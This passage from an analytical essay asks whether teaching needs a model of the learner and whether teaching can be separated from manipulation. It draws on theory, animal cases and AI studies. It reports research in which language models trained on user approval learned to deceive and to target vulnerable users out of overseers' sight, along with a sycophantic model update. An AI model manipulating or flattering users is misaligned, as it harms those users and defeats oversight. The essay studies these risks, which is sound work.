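The proof gives a way to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a hint leads a pupil to the right answer 70% of the time. An experimenter offers the agent two goals, and the agent's first action shows which one it has picked. One goal is that the hint works at most k times in the next 100 attempts, and the other is that it works more than k times. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is near 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability from its choices even if the agent cannot report a number.

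The theorem limits how far the extracted estimate can be from the truth:

```
error ≤ √( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

P = true probability that the action leads to the given next state
n = length of the longest goals the agent can handle, in smaller goals
δ = failure rate (the agent succeeds at least 1 - δ times as often
    as the best possible agent)
```

If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. With goals of length 1,001, the perfect agent's maximum error falls to 0.02. An agent that can handle longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

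Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training handled longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

They also proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that aims only at the very next state, even one that chooses perfectly. Such an agent therefore does not need to have learned the probabilities.

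### Narrow and general teachers

These results do not show that a narrow teacher, such as a flashcard program with one fixed purpose, must have a model of the learner. The theorem does not rule out a model in a flashcard program or a meerkat helper, but it gives no reason to assume one when a rule already explains what the teacher does.

Unlike a fixed rule, a general tutor would need a model of the learner. Such a system could carry out many long plans involving a pupil, such as teaching her fractions, keeping her interested for a term and persuading her to take up chemistry. Because the pupil would be part of its environment, it would need a model that predicts how she responds, whether or not its designers meant to build one. The premise behind the inseparability claim is therefore true for this system, but because of the range of its goals rather than anything special about teaching.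 A general assistant that never taught anyone would also need a model of people if its goals depended on what people do.

The theorem does not imply that a tutor's model reaches level 4, because a model can predict what the pupil will do after a hint without attributing beliefs to her. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but a tutor cannot observe what a pupil thinks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and covers agents that act partly at random, though the estimates are then less accurate.

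The model may also be accurate only in places. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is good at everything, and that an agent's behaviour guarantees an accurate model only of the parts of the world it handles well. An agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of anything its tasks do not depend on. A tutor that is good at choosing hints must therefore predict how pupils respond to hints, but it might be bad at predicting how they respond to flattery or threats.

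The theorem also does not show that the tutor knows much about any one pupil. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that Richens and colleagues infer the model from how an agent matches its behaviour to different tasks, and that a separate proof is needed to show what an agent must store in memory. A tutor could predict pupils in general very well while remembering almost nothing about the one it is teaching.

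### Reasons that nobody had in mind

The reason for a meerkat helper's rule is that live scorpions can hurt young pups, but the helper need not know this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that evolution is full of reasons that no animal represents, and from 1983 he called them "free-floating rationales". He compared them to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before physicists thought of the idea. On this view, the reason for disabling prey was real before biologists first put it into words.

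One objection is that once we know which helpers raised more pups, adding that they had a reason nobody knew doesn't help us predict anything else. The reason can still be a useful summary, because biologists can use it to decide where to look for similar behaviour, such as in other species that feed their young on dangerous prey.

Dennett also thought that we can fully understand natural selection only by treating it as an agent, "Mother Nature", with beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that selection shows real patterns that a purely physical description misses, but argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. This seems right for the meerkats, and it weakens the critic's case. The helpers' rules persisted because they worked, and nothing in the process had to represent why they worked, so there was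 no model of pups for helpers to inherit.

A human designer can have a model of the learner's mind. The person who wrote the error rule for brackets had noticed what pupils do, and may well have attributed a mistaken belief to them, which is level 4. If so, the critic is right that the rule came partly from a theory of mind. But a designer can also work much as selection does. An author who revises frames after trial runs, as Skinner did, could make mistakes rare without asking what pupils were thinking. So a rule that fits its learners well doesn't prove that anyone had a model of their minds.

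### What the running system can do with the knowledge

A comment on the online post *On the nature of purpose* argues that once someone has made and installed a thermostat, the designer's purpose is physically present in it. A critic could extend this argument to the designer's knowledge, though a thermostat holds only a small part of what its designer knew. The designer knows that people leave cold rooms and could use this to end a party early, while the thermostat can only keep the room at the temperature somebody sets.

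This difference matters for manipulation because a system with a model of people could use it for a purpose its makers did not intend. To find out whether a teacher could do this, we can ask what it would take to use its knowledge of learners for a new purpose.

| Teacher | Where the knowledge of learners is | What a new purpose would take |
|---|---|---|
| Meerkat helper | In an inherited rule, at most | Many generations of selection |
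| Tutor with error rules | With the designer, and partly in the rules | A person who writes new rules |
| Program that learns the best order of lessons | In values fitted to pupils' results | A new reward and many more results |
| Tutor built on a language model | In the running system | A new instruction |

The second row needs a qualification, because people can read the rules and use the knowledge in them elsewhere. A dishonest shopkeeper could use a list of common mistakes to write misleading offers, much as a dishonest lender could use the estimates from knowledge tracing. The tutoring program itself could not use the list that way.

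*Thoughts on Human Models* draws a related distinction between two ways a system's output can come to fool people. In the first, the system uses a model of people to search for output they will approve of. In the second, the system has no such model, but engineers keep rejecting versions that look bad to them, and after many rounds the surviving version may have faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant call these in-loop and outer-loop optimisation, and consider the second less worrying because its pressure is weaker.

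The outer loop fits a fixed teaching rule to learners by selecting among versions of it. This can go wrong if a publisher keeps whichever version of a spelling program pupils rate most highly. The program may end up praising them for poor work, even though it contains no model of vanity. But each change requires a new version and another round of ratings, whereas a language model could try a flattering remark, read the pupil's reply and try a different one within a single lesson.

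How to check a teacher therefore depends on where the knowledge behind its teaching is held. An inspector can check a narrow program by reading its rule and asking who wrote it and why, because the program will keep following that rule. Watching good lessons is not enough to check a general tutor, since it could also use the knowledge that makes them good for purposes that no lesson has yet revealed.

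## Manipulation that needs no model of a mind

Simple rules can teach a pupil without a model of her mind, so they may also be able to manipulate her without one. If they can, an inspector who finds no such model in a tutoring program's rule cannot conclude from that alone that the program is safe.

Whether manipulation needs a model of a mind depends partly on the definition, as it did with teaching. Many philosophers describe manipulation as intentional, which would exclude most animals. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulative output as output that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and that is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A system can meet all these conditions without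 intending anything or representing the person it affects. For animals, a simpler test is whether the sender changes the receiver's behaviour in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

### A chick that sounds like a brood

The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another bird, such as a reed warbler. A few hours after hatching, still naked and blind, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or young out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about five weeks, even as it grows far larger than they are. According to Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, they bring it about as much food as they would an average brood of their own.

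Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how one chick gets so much. To test whether size was enough, they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, as heavy as a cuckoo, in a warbler's nest. The warblers fed it less than they would feed a cuckoo. The chicks also differed in how fast they called:

| Chicks in the nest | Begging calls per second |
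|---|---|
| One reed warbler | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush | About 1 |
| A whole brood of reed warblers | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo | 5.6 |

When the researchers placed a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick and played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. A recording of a warbler brood had the same effect. Parents did not feed their own broods more when the loudspeaker played the calls of a single warbler chick, so the presence of a loudspeaker alone did not explain the extra feeding. Davies suggests that warblers use both sight and sound to decide how much food to bring, and that the cuckoo's rapid calls make up for it having only one open mouth to show them.

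Calls played through a loudspeaker worked on the warblers as effectively as the cuckoo did, so exploiting them does not require a model of a warbler's mind. Recorded calls misled meerkat helpers in the playback experiment for a similar reason. An animal that relies on a cue can parent or teach well while the cue is reliable, but others can exploit it if they can produce the cue at will.

Davies recounts the biologist Arnon Lotem's argument that warblers do better by not learning what their own chicks look like. A pair that raised a cuckoo in its first brood would learn the cuckoo's appearance and reject its own young in later years. Accepting any chick in the nest does less harm on average, and the cuckoo benefits from this acceptance.

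Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to the host. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo usually lays in the nests of superb fairy-wrens, and its newly hatched chicks beg much as fairy-wren chicks do. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved young cuckoos to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the cuckoos' calls changed in pitch range and length over the following days until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks.

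Davies had asked in 1999 whether cuckoos inherit their calls or whether host parents shape them by responding better to some than to others. If parents shape them, a chick only has to vary its begging and repeat whatever brings food. The thornbill result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A chick that learned this way would be manipulating its foster parents at level 2, relying only on how they responded.

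Inherited manipulation can also fail on an unfamiliar host. Cuckoo calls have made red-winged blackbirds feed nestlings more often, but *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that exaggerated begging reduced parental care by an uncommon host.

### False alarms that change

The fork-tailed drongo, a black bird of southern Africa, has a more flexible trick. It spends over a quarter of its time following other animals, including meerkats and pied babblers. When it sees a predator it gives an alarm, and its companions run for cover. With the drongo as a sentry, they can spend less time on watch and more on finding food. But when one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food the animal drops.

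For *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) followed 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for nearly 850 hours and saw 688 attempts at theft. Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. Drongos in this population used 51 types of call in false alarms, 45 of them imitations of other species, and each bird had between 9 and 32 types.

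Two experiments with babblers tested what a drongo gains from such a large repertoire. In one, the researchers gave 20 babblers some food and played each of them four sounds, 20 minutes apart: a drongo's ordinary territorial call, its own alarm, its imitation of a starling's alarm and its imitation of a babbler's alarm. Babblers took longer to return to their food after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm. They did not respond differently to the imitation of their own species' alarm than to the imitation of the starling's.

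The other experiment tested whether babblers respond less to a repeated alarm. Twenty-two babblers heard three alarms in a row. Their response shrank when all three were the same, but when the third was a different type, they responded as strongly as they had at first. This happened whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the starling imitation or the other way round.

Wild drongos behaved as if they took advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts on the same target, they changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it if the previous attempt had failed (P = 0.039), and after a failure, those that changed it were more likely to get the food (P = 0.045). Both P values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the data are observational, so something else about the situation may have affected both the call and the outcome. The babbler experiments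 make the link more credible because they show why changing the call should work.

### How feedback could produce the switching

Some researchers regard such flexible deception as evidence of theory of mind. A person in the drongo's place might reason that the babbler no longer believes the starling alarm and needs to hear something else. Yong (2014), in *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies*, quotes the animal intelligence researcher Nathan Emery, who thinks a "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy would produce the same behaviour. The drongo would repeat a call that gets the food and try another when that call fails.

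A running score for each call is one way to implement this. The formula below is the one that a tutoring program can use to decide when a pupil may move on, with the drongo's success in place of the pupil's:

```
use the call with the highest score

if the target drops its food:  new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3
if the target ignores the call: new score = 0.7 × old score
```

Suppose a drongo's own alarm call has a score of 0.60 and its starling imitation has a score of 0.55. The drongo uses its own alarm and steals a grub from a babbler, which raises that call's score to 0.72. The babbler grows used to the alarm and ignores it next time, so the score falls to 0.50. The starling imitation now has the higher score, so the drongo switches to it. If the imitation works, its score rises to 0.69 and the drongo keeps using it. The drongo can therefore switch calls when the babbler stops believing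 the first one, even though it stores only a score for each call.

Strict win-stay, lose-shift does not quite match the field data. Drongos changed their call on 74% of 151 attempts, or about 112 times. The comparison of success after a failed attempt covered 60 attempts. If those were all the attempts that followed a failure, at least 50 or so changes must have come after a success. Drongos may instead usually change their call, and do so even more often after a failure. This is sensible because babblers begin to lose interest in a call even when it has just worked. This habit requires remembering the last call and its result, but not representing what the babbler believes.

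Flower told Yong that he doubts drongos intentionally manipulate other animals' minds. He suspects that they keep doing what has brought them food, and experiment when nothing works. The observations do not rule out that drongos understand their victims, just as the playback did not rule out that meerkats infer how capable a pup is. An experimenter could test this by replacing the babbler with another one after a call has stopped working. A drongo that kept track of what each victim had heard could go back to the old call, since it would be new to this babbler, whereas a drongo that only tracked how well each call had worked overall would avoid it.

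Babblers, which drongos deceive with false alarms, also teach their own nestlings what a purr means. The purring adult and the drongo both use a sound to make another bird move, and neither needs to represent what that bird thinks. They differ in that the adult's purr leads the young bird to food, while the drongo's false alarm lets the drongo take food from the bird it deceives.

### Two messages and one score

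A program can find a manipulative message in the same way. Suppose a company that sells a mathematics program wants pupils to open it in the evening. It writes two messages and sends each to 500 pupils chosen at random:

- Message A shows one line of working for 3(2x − 5) = 9 and asks the pupil to find the mistake.
- Message B tells her that all her friends have overtaken her, whether or not they have.

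The program then follows a rule:

```
for each message:
    score = successes ÷ pupils who received it
send everyone the message with the higher score
```

The results here are invented:

| Message | Pupils who received it | Clicked on it | Passed next week's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, find the mistake | 500 | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) |
| B, friends have overtaken you | 500 | 225 (45%) | 240 (48%) |

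The program sends everyone whichever option has the higher success rate. If a success is a pass in next week's test, that is A, the better lesson, by 60% to 48%; if a success is a click, it is B, the better lure, by 45% to 20%. The two versions of the program differ only in which column they read. Both store a few totals and have no representation of algebra, envy or any pupil.

Someone at the company thought of message B, and probably had a theory about what worries schoolchildren. But the program would also have kept B if it had assembled the words at random from a stock of phrases. With enough phrases and pupils, such a search can find a lure that nobody had thought of.

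The program can also target its lures without a model of anyone. Suppose it keeps separate scores for pupils who log in after midnight, and B gets clicks from 70% of them and A from 10%. If A does better with the other pupils, the program will send B only to the late ones. Those pupils may be lonely or anxious. The program uses only the time of day, a level 1 cue, but it still picks out the pupils whom the message exploits most easily.

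Drongos' false alarms work partly because their true alarms are worth heeding, which suggests another danger for such a program. A tutoring program that sent only lures would soon lose its pupils, but one that taught well most evenings could keep their trust and still send occasional lures.

### Language models trained on approval

A language model starts the same kind of search with a broad model of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

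Suppose 70% of vulnerable users and 70% of other users approve of an honest reply, while all the vulnerable users but only 20% of the others approve of a manipulative one. Training for user approval could then reward manipulating only the vulnerable users.

| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 70.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.20 | 21.6% |
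| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 70.6% |

Manipulating everyone would sharply lower the model's score, so training removes that policy. Manipulating only vulnerable users raises the score by 0.6 percentage points, which may be enough for training to reinforce it. An engineer who checked a random sample of 20 conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

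Williams and colleagues also tried remedies, such as adding safety training or using another language model to filter out bad replies. These helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users in the study were simulated, and real people may give fewer or less obvious signs of vulnerability. The result is therefore better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of how often it does so in products.

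A milder case occurred in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively agreeable. In its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed. Nobody at the company had intended to make the model flatter users, but the ratings, like clicks, rewarded something other than what served them.

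A drongo with 17 calls has to find out which of them works, whereas these language models have already learned from human writing how people flatter, reassure and threaten one another, so feedback only has to reinforce the tactics that win approval. Training on approval can therefore produce manipulation with or without a model of humans, but such a model gives the training far more tactics to select from.

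### How much it helps to know the person

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of manipulation in everyday advice, in which 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talked with GPT-4o. Each person chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their personality, values and circumstances. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging 5 to 10 messages with the model.

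The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. In four, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer the person towards either something harmful, such as needless spending, or something helpful, such as cheaper options. In the other two, it had no such instructions. In half the conditions, the model also received the person's questionnaire answers. GPT-4o followed written instructions throughout, and nobody trained it on the participants' reactions.

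Beliefs moved by an average of 3.3 points. The typical change was close to zero, but changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average combines all six conditions, so it does not show the effect of the harmful instructions or whether the questionnaires increased it.

Shen and colleagues ran a further test that gives indirect evidence about the questionnaires. They asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's profile raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 for one model and barely changed it for the others. If a profile barely helps a model predict how much a conversation will change someone's rating, it may not help much in deciding what to say to them either. However, the conversations may already have revealed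 much of the relevant information, especially where GPT-4o had used the profile to write its replies.

The models were also poorly calibrated. GPT-4o, which had held the conversations, predicted an average change of only 2.0 points, while two of the others predicted more than 5. Existing methods of rating manipulation did worse. Only one correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and its correlation was 0.14. A system can evidently shift beliefs without accurately predicting the shift, and someone looking for recognisable tactics may miss the shift.

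Other studies, summarised by Shen and colleagues, tested tailoring directly and had mixed results. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages about products, health and politics were more persuasive when fitted to people's psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that tailored political messages brought only mixed gains over generic ones, which were already persuasive. Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave models hidden aims in conversations about money and emotional problems. People moved towards harmful choices, and models with only a hidden aim influenced them almost as much as models that also had explicit psychological strategies.

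*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect than either. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the gain may have come from misrepresentation, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as a means of manipulation.

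These language models still rely on a model of people, since even an untailored message draws on what they have learned about people in general. The studies compare messages based on that general knowledge alone with messages that also use facts about one person, and they suggest that the facts often add little. None of them tests a persuader that has no model of people, such as the cuckoo or the two-message program.

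### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People may call a teaching system safe because it has no learner model, because it does not change during use, or because its makers selected it to benefit the learner. The examples show that a system can have the first two properties without having been selected to benefit those it affects.

| Example | No model of the individual | Fixed during use | Selected for the receiver's benefit |
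|---|---|---|---|
| Meerkat helper | Yes, as far as the evidence shows | Probably | Largely, since pups are often relatives |
| Common cuckoo chick | Yes | Probably | No |
| Drongo with a score for each call | Yes | Its rule is fixed, but its choice of call changes | No |
| Two-message program scored by tests | Yes | Only after it has chosen | Yes, as far as the test measures benefit |
| Two-message program scored by clicks | Yes | Only after it has chosen | No |
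| GPT-4o with a hidden harmful aim | No, since the conversation serves as a record | Yes | Not for this use |

A program without a learner model cannot use manipulation that depends on remembering a particular person. For example, it cannot record that a pupil gave in to flattery on Monday and use that to decide to flatter her again on Thursday. It can still send her a lure that works on most people, or one chosen by a cue such as the time of day. A system without a learner model may also have a detailed model of people in general, as a language model does at the start of a conversation with a stranger.

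A system that is fixed during use cannot discover a trick that its rule does not already allow. If the company stopped the two-message program from learning once it had chosen the lesson, later clicks could not turn it towards the lure. But a fixed system keeps any trick it already has, and some fixed rules allow varied behaviour. "If this call fails, try another" never changes, yet it produces a series of different false calls. A language model can also change tactics within a conversation after its training has ended. Fixing a system protects the pupil best when the rule is short enough for an inspector to work out everything it could do.

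Selection for the learner's benefit is the only one of the three that protects against a built-in lure. This is why the program scored by tests dropped message B. But selection protects only what is measured. If the false message about friends had raised test scores, the program would have kept it, because the test doesn't record whether a message is true or how it makes a pupil feel. The protection also ends if a new owner scores the program by clicks instead and lets it choose again.

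A message that helps 98 pupils and exploits two can have the best average score in the trial, so a company that selects messages for their benefit to pupils in general will keep it. To find such a message, the company would have to look separately at the pupils who did worst.

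## Whether the examples separate teaching from manipulation

A critic of the inseparability claim can turn the meerkats, the ants and the simple programs into an argument with five premises:

1. These animals and programs teach.
2. They do so without a model of the learner's mind.
3. Their pupils learn something useful.
4. Nobody can turn such a teacher to manipulation without rebuilding it.
5. What is true of these teachers is also true of the teaching that people want from AI.

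If all five are true, AI can provide that teaching without gaining the means to manipulate anyone.

Which premises the critic needs depends on the version of the claim. The strong version is that no system can teach anything useful without a model of humans that it could also use to manipulate them. A single counterexample refutes this, so the critic needs only one teacher for which premises 1 to 4 hold. The weaker version is that the better and more general a system's teaching is, the more it shares with manipulation. This version allows that a very simple teacher may share almost nothing with a manipulator, so the examples test it only at the low end of quality and generality. To reject it, the critic also needs premise 5.

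### Learning without a model of the learner

The best objection to calling these cases teaching is that ants only tell one another where food is, and Skinner himself denied that his machine taught. The critic can drop the word "teaching". The argument works equally well if the examples merely "help a pupil to learn", because people want AI tutors on the grounds that pupils would learn from them.

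A defender can reply to premise 2 that the rule contains a hidden model of the learner. The person who wrote the rule often did have such a model. *Example-tracing Tutors* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2015) divides the work of building one kind of tutoring program into six parts, the first of which is to study how pupils think about the subject. Premise 2 therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that the teacher has no model of the learner's mind while it is teaching. This narrower claim is enough for the critic, because a running program cannot use what only its author knows.

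One objection to premise 3 is that the gains are small or would have come anyway. Meerkat pups without extra lessons presumably catch up, and the largest school trial of a tutoring program also included teachers. But the strong claim fails if even one of these animals or programs is a useful teacher, and the LISP tutor was.

### What it takes to turn a simple teacher

Premise 4 is harder to defend, because cuckoo chicks and a program that counts clicks can manipulate without any model of a mind. A teacher that lacks such a model might therefore still be easy to turn into a manipulator.

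A program that drills fractions might show an exercise, compare the pupil's answer with a stored one, print "right" or "wrong", and move her on after three correct answers in a row. Anyone who can edit the stored answers can make it teach that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 without changing the program's rule. A flashcard program is just as easy to misuse, because the rule it uses to drill French verbs will drill the sentence "Brand X makes the safest car seats" just as efficiently.

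If "rebuilding" means rewriting the rule, premise 4 is false. A more accurate premise is that anyone who uses such a teacher to mislead pupils has to supply the trick, and the teacher cannot invent another or adapt the trick to a particular pupil. The false answer key, for example, misleads pupils only about fractions. Even this premise holds only if the teacher's rule and content are both fixed, so it does not cover the program that chose between two messages by their scores.

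The false answer key works because the program has been right before and the pupil trusts it. Any teacher worth listening to can mislead its pupils about its own subject, so even in the simplest case teaching and manipulation both rely on the pupil's trust. The inseparability claim, however, is about a shared human model. The fractions program is useful without any human model, so the strong claim is false.

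A commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* thought even the milder idea of closeness in design space sounded like "magical thinking", and gave the example of Taylor, a police data scientist. Detectives are wasting time on crimes that nobody ever solves, so Taylor wants to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to past cases and predict which new ones are solvable. The commenter asks whether we should stop Taylor because this formula is too close to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime.

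The examples do not separate teaching from manipulation. Taylor's formula is a good counterexample to the view that every statistical model of human behaviour is dangerous. It multiplies a few recorded facts by weights and returns a probability. A burglar who stole it could compare several planned burglaries and pick the one detectives were least likely to solve, but would have to think of the plans without its help.

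The example is a weaker objection to what Kumar and Garrabrant wrote, because they had in mind an AGI with a good psychological model of people. Such a system could think of the plans itself and predict how detectives would respond to each one. How close a predictive model brings a system to manipulation therefore depends on the system's other abilities, especially how wide a range of actions it can invent and compare, and the fractions program cannot compare any.

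### A fractions drill and a doubtful adult

Suppose a newspaper reports that 40% of 1,000 randomly chosen adults surveyed had put off seeing a dentist because of the cost. The newspaper concludes that the true figure for the country's 50 million adults is probably between 37% and 43%. A man in an evening statistics class says he doesn't believe it, and his tutor has to find out why.

He might think that 1,000 people are too few to represent 50 million. He might suspect whoever paid for the survey, or know nobody who has put off seeing a dentist. He might also be right to doubt it, for example if most of the people chosen refused to answer. Whichever reason he has, he gives the same answer when asked whether he accepts the figure.

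| Level | Drilling fractions | Finding out why the man doubts the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same graded exercises teach most pupils something | A standard explanation of sampling helps only if sampling is what troubles him |
| 1 | The pupil's school year is a fair guide to where she should start | His age or education is a poor guide to his reason |
| 2 | Her answers show when to move on and which common mistakes to correct | A list of common objections helps if his is on it and he chooses it |
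| 3 | An estimate of what she has learned adds little | He may understand sampling perfectly and still doubt the survey |
| 4 | The teacher seldom needs to know what she believes | The tutor succeeds by working out what he believes |

A level 2 program could make some progress with the man. Like one of Crowder's branching books, it could offer him ten common objections and answer the one he picks. But people sometimes give a respectable reason in place of the real one. He might choose "the sample is too small", read a clear explanation and remain unconvinced, because he suspects that dentists paid for the survey to win public money. The program would record a failure without any information about its cause. A tutor who guesses that he suspects the dentists is attributing a belief to him, which is level 4.

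A manipulator would want the same information as an honest tutor, because both have to work out whom the man trusts and what would change his mind. Once they learn of his suspicion, the tutor can show him who paid for the survey and how to check the wording of its questions, while the manipulator can tell him, falsely, that people like him ran it.

The two tasks also differ in how to tell whether the teaching has worked. The fractions program has an answer key, but the survey task has none, and the man may be right to doubt the survey. If the tutor's score goes up whenever the man accepts the survey, the score rewards persuasion even if the survey is flawed. A better test would give him several new surveys, some of them flawed, and check whether he can tell which to believe.

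Premise 5 is therefore false as a general statement, because it fails for lessons that depend on finding out what somebody thinks. It does hold for drills, vocabulary and step-by-step algebra, which make up a good deal of schooling.

The weaker inseparability claim, which the defender might still accept, is right about more general teaching but not about better teaching. An author can improve the fractions program by choosing better exercises or requiring five correct answers instead of three. Neither change gives the program any information about people, so its teaching gets better without coming any closer to manipulation. A broad human model doesn't guarantee better teaching either, since pupils who practised with GPT Tutor did no better in their exam than pupils with a textbook. But a single system that has to teach fractions and also talk to the doubtful man needs a human model for his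 lesson, and it will still have that model when it teaches fractions.

### The price of writing the rules by hand

A defender of narrow programs might hope to avoid this by building a separate one for every subject. Older estimates put the work at 200 to 300 hours for each hour of instruction. *Example Tracing Tutors* (Aleven, 2009) reports on designers' use of tools meant to reduce this work. The designer solves a problem on screen while the software records each step. The designer then adds other acceptable solutions, hints and replies to common mistakes, all without writing code. The finished tutor compares a pupil's steps with the recording.

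| Tutor or test | Instruction built | Hours of work per hour of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 10 hours | 48 |
| Quantities in chemical reactions | 12 hours | 85 |
| Equations for everyday situations | About 3 hours | 87 |
| Whole-number division | 6 hours | 107 |
| Worked examples in algebra | About half an hour | 240 |
| Judging one's own skill in geometry | 45 minutes | 540 |
| Geometry test | 30 minutes | 720 |

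Only the larger projects cost much less per hour than the older estimates. Designers spend most of their effort planning the screens and working out the solutions for each new type of problem. They can then produce more problems of the same type by filling in a spreadsheet.

The lowest figure also probably understates the work a school would need to do. The fractions tutor took 12 weeks, or about 480 hours, to build, and its 10 hours of instruction consisted of four versions of the same 2.5-hour course, which the researchers needed for an experiment. A school would need only one version, which would have taken less than 480 hours to build but probably more than a quarter of that. This works out to between 48 and 192 hours of work per hour of instruction. Aleven warns that all these estimates are rough, because the older projects were larger and may have produced better tutors. The figure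 for another set of tools was 28 to 40 hours, but Aleven and colleagues point out that this counted only the time that authors spent using the tools.

*Tools for Building Tutors, and Tutors for Computing Education* puts a typical one-semester college course at 195 hours of student activity. At 48 hours of work per hour of activity, one course would take 9,360 hours, or four and a half person-years of full-time work. At the older rate of 200, it would take nearly 19. Twelve years of schooling, with 800 hours of lessons a year, would take about 220 person-years at the first rate and 920 at the second. A national government could afford that, and would have to pay for most of it only once.

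The limited range of lessons that hand-written rules can handle is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Aleven and colleagues write that their tutors suit problems with a moderate number of possible solutions. The tools are not designed for conversation in ordinary language, and they have had only limited testing in subjects where every problem has its own structure. One partial exception is a tutor made with the tools that aimed to teach students about cultural differences by showing them a French film and asking them to predict how people in it would behave.

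A conversation with the doubtful man would be much harder to write in advance. Suppose he could say any of five things at each of six turns, and the right reply depends on everything he has said so far. The author would have to prepare 19,530 replies (5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ + 5⁶). Many of them could be the same, but the author would have to know which, and would still have no reply ready if the man said something other than those five things.

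### The debate over doing without human models

Another comment on *Thoughts on Human Models* argues more generally that AI systems without human models will never perform well enough. The comment reasons that a system could behave in an enormous number of ways, only a few of which people want, and that each bit of information about what they want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will therefore be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. A system that has them all understands people very well, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

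The same arithmetic shows why teachers with no model of the learner's mind do well at some tasks. Three answers marked right or wrong can form only eight patterns, so a program that has no other information can choose between at most eight next lessons. Eight is plenty for a fractions drill, because the program's author has already settled nearly everything else and most pupils need much the same thing. The doubtful man could have almost any reason for his doubt, so eight lessons would be far too few for him.

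According to the comment, developers could give up this performance only if the whole world agreed to do so or one developer was far ahead of the rest. Those conditions are hard to meet for AI in general, but a school choosing software to teach fractions doesn't have to meet them, because it would lose little or no performance on that task.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a later debate on the question between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what "close" should mean. He still thought a system that models people might turn into one that manipulates them, but he now worried more that an observer could not tell the two apart. He thought that with enough research, people might learn to tell whether a very capable system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope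 of telling whether a system that thinks about people does so to help them or to manipulate them.

This version of closeness fits teaching better than the original one about bugs. An inspector can read the fractions program and see that it only marks answers. If a tutor asks the doubtful man whose figures he would trust, the inspector learns very little about whether the tutor is honest, because an honest tutor and a dishonest one would both ask. A commenter on the original post observed that there is a continuum between honest and dishonest persuasion. But in a subject such as physics, tricking the judge is very different from mastering the subject, so it should be easier to notice.

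Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about detecting it. Engineers could, for example, look for signs of deception inside the system or check how it would have behaved in other situations. He also preferred to think of human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and less on whether people supply the feedback that trains it.

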